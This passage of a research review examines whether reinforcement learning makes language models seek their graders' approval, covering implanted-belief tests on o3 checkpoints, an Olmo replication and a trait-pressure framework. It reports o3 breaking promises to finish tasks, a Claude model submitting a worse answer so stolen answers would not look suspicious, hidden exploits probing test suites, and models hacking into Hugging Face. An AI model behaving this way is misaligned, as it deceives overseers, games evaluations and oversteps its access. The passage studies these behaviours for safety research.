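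Better recall is also the most serious rival explanation for the overall rise. A later checkpoint might absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. The small changes in the other pairings don't rule this out, because better recall would magnify even a slight early preference for the grader but would create no gap between users and leadership in a model that cares about them equally. The researchers examined these explanations separately and found that none could adequately account for the rise.

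They trained only one copy for each combination, so some of the variation will be due to chance. In an earlier check on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, they repeated one combination five times with different samples of documents, and the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. The samples overlapped by more than 80%, so the rates would probably have varied more with fully independent samples. The larger limitation is that all the results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short, simple tasks.

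### Two tests of honesty

A preference for the grader's quotation marks is harmless, so the same researchers set out to test something more important. They wrote documents about situations where a rule prevents an AI from finishing its task. In one version, the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

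The model then had to write some code, which required a restricted editing tool. A supervisor would grant the necessary permission only if the model promised never to use that tool, so the model could not both keep its promise and finish the task. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise, in about 300 attempts each.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
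|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the o3 run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the o3 run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading those that led it to believe the grader rewarded finishing. Its behaviour changed only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Perhaps it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, so the first set of documents added nothing new. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set than before, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent.

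In one run, the late checkpoint noted in its written reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then wrote that it could admit it couldn't finish, predicted that the unit tests would fail if it did, and settled on making the promise and breaking it. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

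In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to regulators. Again, the model's beliefs about the grader changed the late checkpoint's behaviour a great deal and the early one's only a little. In both tests, a developer who saw only the honest behaviour could easily mistake it for a commitment to honesty.

### A replication that found no effect

In early December 2026, a researcher posting as vigji tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a test suite, assigns the reward. Olmo suits the question because its developers published versions from before and after this stage of training. The effect did not replicate, which vigji called bad for the research but good for Olmo's alignment.

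Olmo's training may have done less to encourage reasoning about graders. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. The result agrees with Mallen and Shlegeris's argument about varied training, and the model also gives a scaling law. Even a way of thinking that starts out very rare can dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. On a log-log plot of starting probability against diversity, the boundary between dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires diversity to grow by a roughly constant factor.

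The toy model predicts a difference of this kind if o3 trained on a much wider range of tasks than Olmo. The amount of training could matter too. *Olmo 3* reports that Ai2, the institute behind the model, later extended reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter version by 21 days on 224 graphics processors. That is a large run for an open model, but without a comparable figure for o3, it is hard to know how much the two models' training differed.

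The other possibility is that the method failed on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results. In early experiments, models could answer direct questions about an implanted belief but often failed to use it while coding. They made the beliefs more prominent by leaving out ordinary text and a special prefix that earlier users of the technique had included, but recall stayed low on some tasks. They warn that if a new model shows no effect, it is unclear at first whether the model lacks the motive or the set-up is poor.

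The words in the documents might also fail to match the model's own concepts. OpenAI's models probably represent OpenAI's grader and leadership, while a model from another developer may represent its training in other terms, or hardly at all. Kimi's score rose only modestly after it had openly learned to hack its tests, which suggests that the measurement can understate reward-seeking in such models.

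A control would help to decide between these explanations. Someone could train a copy of Olmo to please its grader and measure that copy in the same way. If the copy showed a large gap, the lack of one in ordinary Olmo would be good evidence that Olmo is not a reward-seeker. If the copy showed no gap, the method would be flawed.

Alexander Meinke, who supervised the original study, makes a much stronger claim than one training run supports. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke's main example is an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded this, so the models must have worked it out in pursuit of a high score. But a model that had learned to finish its task whatever the obstacles might also break into a website,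 without any belief about a grader. Olmo may also be an exception to the convergence.

### Signs that models think about their graders

Other developers have found related behaviour with different methods. Højmark and colleagues collect several findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report how the company tested each model. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

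Models can also reason about graders without writing it down. Anthropic monitored Opus 4.8's activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward. Both this distinction and the unwritten reasoning about graders became clearer as training went on.

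Awareness alone is weak evidence of a motive, so Højmark and colleagues describe these findings as consistent with their own, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic altered Fable 5's activations to weaken its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so it was using that representation or something closely tied to it. But the alteration could also have lowered reward by impairing the model's general ability. The result would be more convincing if performance had fallen only where the grader rewarded something other than what the task required.

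OpenAI's models provide some behavioural evidence. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so counting written mentions would evidently miss some cases. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. It had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software.

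### Training on good behaviour

If reinforcement learning can spread a concern for graders beyond the tasks that produced it, it might also spread better traits. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it can. When its researchers rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) in realistic situations, the models improved on a broad range of alignment tests.

OpenAI did not release its training data or environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own and applied the method to gpt-oss-20b. Training lasted 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, for a total of 51,200 attempts. The model improved on the trained traits in subject areas it had not seen, did better on general alignment tests and became harder to corrupt with requests to play a malicious character.

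The gains were much smaller on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but so far the independent support for OpenAI's result comes mainly from one small model.

A success like this has two possible explanations. Reward may have strengthened a real disposition to be truthful, which then carried over to new situations. Or the model may have learned that graders favour truthfulness and behaved accordingly in tests that also looked graded. The second explanation deserves attention because the late o3 checkpoint was honest in 91% of attempts when it believed that the grader favoured honesty. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its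 graders.

The contrastive method could distinguish a truthful disposition from a wish to please the grader. After training a model on good traits, researchers could implant the belief that graders now reward deception while developers still want honesty. The model should stay honest if it has a truthful disposition, but not if it was only trying to please the grader.

### Measuring the pressure on a trait

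All these experiments compare models after different amounts of training, so they show that a trait became more common but not why. On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and others at Apollo developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they checked it on different models and reinforcement learning pipelines. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the behavioural selection model, which does not quantify these pressures.

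The odds rule from the discussion of that model gives a simple example of a pressure as a number. Let p be the share of a model's answers that have some trait, and ΔR the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. A small update of strength η then changes the share by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta R$$

The quantity p(1 − p)ΔR is the covariance between the trait and the reward, which measures how much they vary together. Suppose 40% of a coding agent's answers include reasoning about the grader, and these receive an average reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.5. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048, so with η = 1, one update raises the share to about 45%.

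The covariance of 0.048 doesn't show why those answers earned more. The agent may have guessed what the tests would accept. Or it may tend to think about the grader in the same answers where it checks its work, and the checking earned the extra reward. Under this rule, grader reasoning becomes equally common either way. But in the first case the developers need better tests, while in the second they could reward the agent for checking its work and lose nothing if it stopped thinking about graders.

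An analysis that separates such causes would therefore be more useful than the total. Apollo Research says it aims to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause, and to quantify arguments that researchers have mostly made in words. The disagreement between the o3 and Olmo results is a good case for this kind of analysis. If grader reasoning earned extra reward throughout o3's training but almost never in Olmo's, the two results would be compatible.

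### Reward as shaper and as goal

Turner argues that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. The beneficial-trait experiments fit this thesis well if the traits persist when the model believes nobody is rewarding them. The Olmo results also fit it, if the method works on Olmo. Anthropic's findings on awareness are compatible with either Turner's thesis or the view that reward becomes the goal, except for the experiment that weakened Fable 5's representation of the grader, which leans towards the second view. Trait Selection Decomposition favours neither view, since it can measure the pressure on any trait.

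The o3 and reward-hacker results are harder to explain if the policy consists only of habits. Two copies of one model wrote different code because they held different beliefs about the grader, so they must have used those beliefs. But the style tests are far from showing that reward was the model's main goal. A model gives up almost nothing by using the quotation marks the grader prefers, so even a slight tendency to please the grader would be enough to produce this behaviour.

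The promise test comes closer to showing what Turner in 2022 called a reward optimiser, which reliably puts reward ahead of completing the task. When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise in 91% of attempts, giving up its only way to finish. With the beliefs reversed, it kept its promise in only 13%. On that task, the checkpoint's behaviour looks very much like the choice Turner described.

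It does not meet the stricter conditions that Turner set in 2025, which require the same preference across varied tasks and an attempt to influence the reward signal itself. The checkpoint never tried to interfere with its grader. The method also can't show why a model seeks approval. The results are therefore evidence of reward-seeking as OpenAI defines it, at least late in one training run, but they don't show what the model would do if it could set its own reward.
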